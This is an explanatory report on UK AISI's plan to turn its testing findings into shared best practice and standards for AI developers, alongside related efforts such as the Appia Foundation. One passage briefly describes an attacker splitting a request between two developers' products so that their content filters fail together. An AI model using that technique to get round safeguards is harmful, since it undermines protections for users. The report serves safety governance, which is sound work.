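UK AISI wants to use what it learns from one company to improve practice at others. On 12 October 2026 it published a plan to help developers establish technical best practice, which could later inform formal standards. UK AISI argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that risks were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. It plans to draw on its three years of testing and to work with CAISSI and industry.

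The plan followed Burnham's speech to the United Nations on 22 September. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish news report, quotes his promise to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted countries to work towards common principles and standards that would give them the transparency and access they needed.

UK AISI describes its job as including sharing ways to reduce specific risks and turning research findings into best practices and standards. For example, if it found that two developers' filters work well separately but fail when an attacker splits a request between their products, it could warn both companies and also write a general rule that developers should test their products together before release. A third developer that has never worked with the institute could then avoid the same mistake.

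A shared standard would also make it easier to judge a company's response. At present, a developer can respond to a finding with whatever change it considers sufficient. If there were an agreed minimum, an auditor or a customer could check whether the change met it. Such checks can give even a voluntary standard some force, for instance if a government department refuses to buy models from companies that don't meet it.

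OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes another group working on standards, the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will write open specifications meant to turn international standards into practical assessments. Developers' help is valuable because they know which checks are feasible, but they also have an incentive to favor checks they can already pass. UK AISI could counter this by contributing anonymized descriptions of the weaknesses it has found at several companies.

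In the United States, the White House and leading AI companies have issued a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Formal standards usually need broad agreement, which takes time and can limit the requirements to what most companies already do. They may also cover how to build a safeguard but not what to do when an outsider breaks it. To make companies' responses easier to trace, a standard would have to require developers to record each outside finding, name the person responsible for handling it, set a deadline for a response and note whether the evaluator had retested the fix. An auditor could then check that record without the company publishing any jailbreaks.
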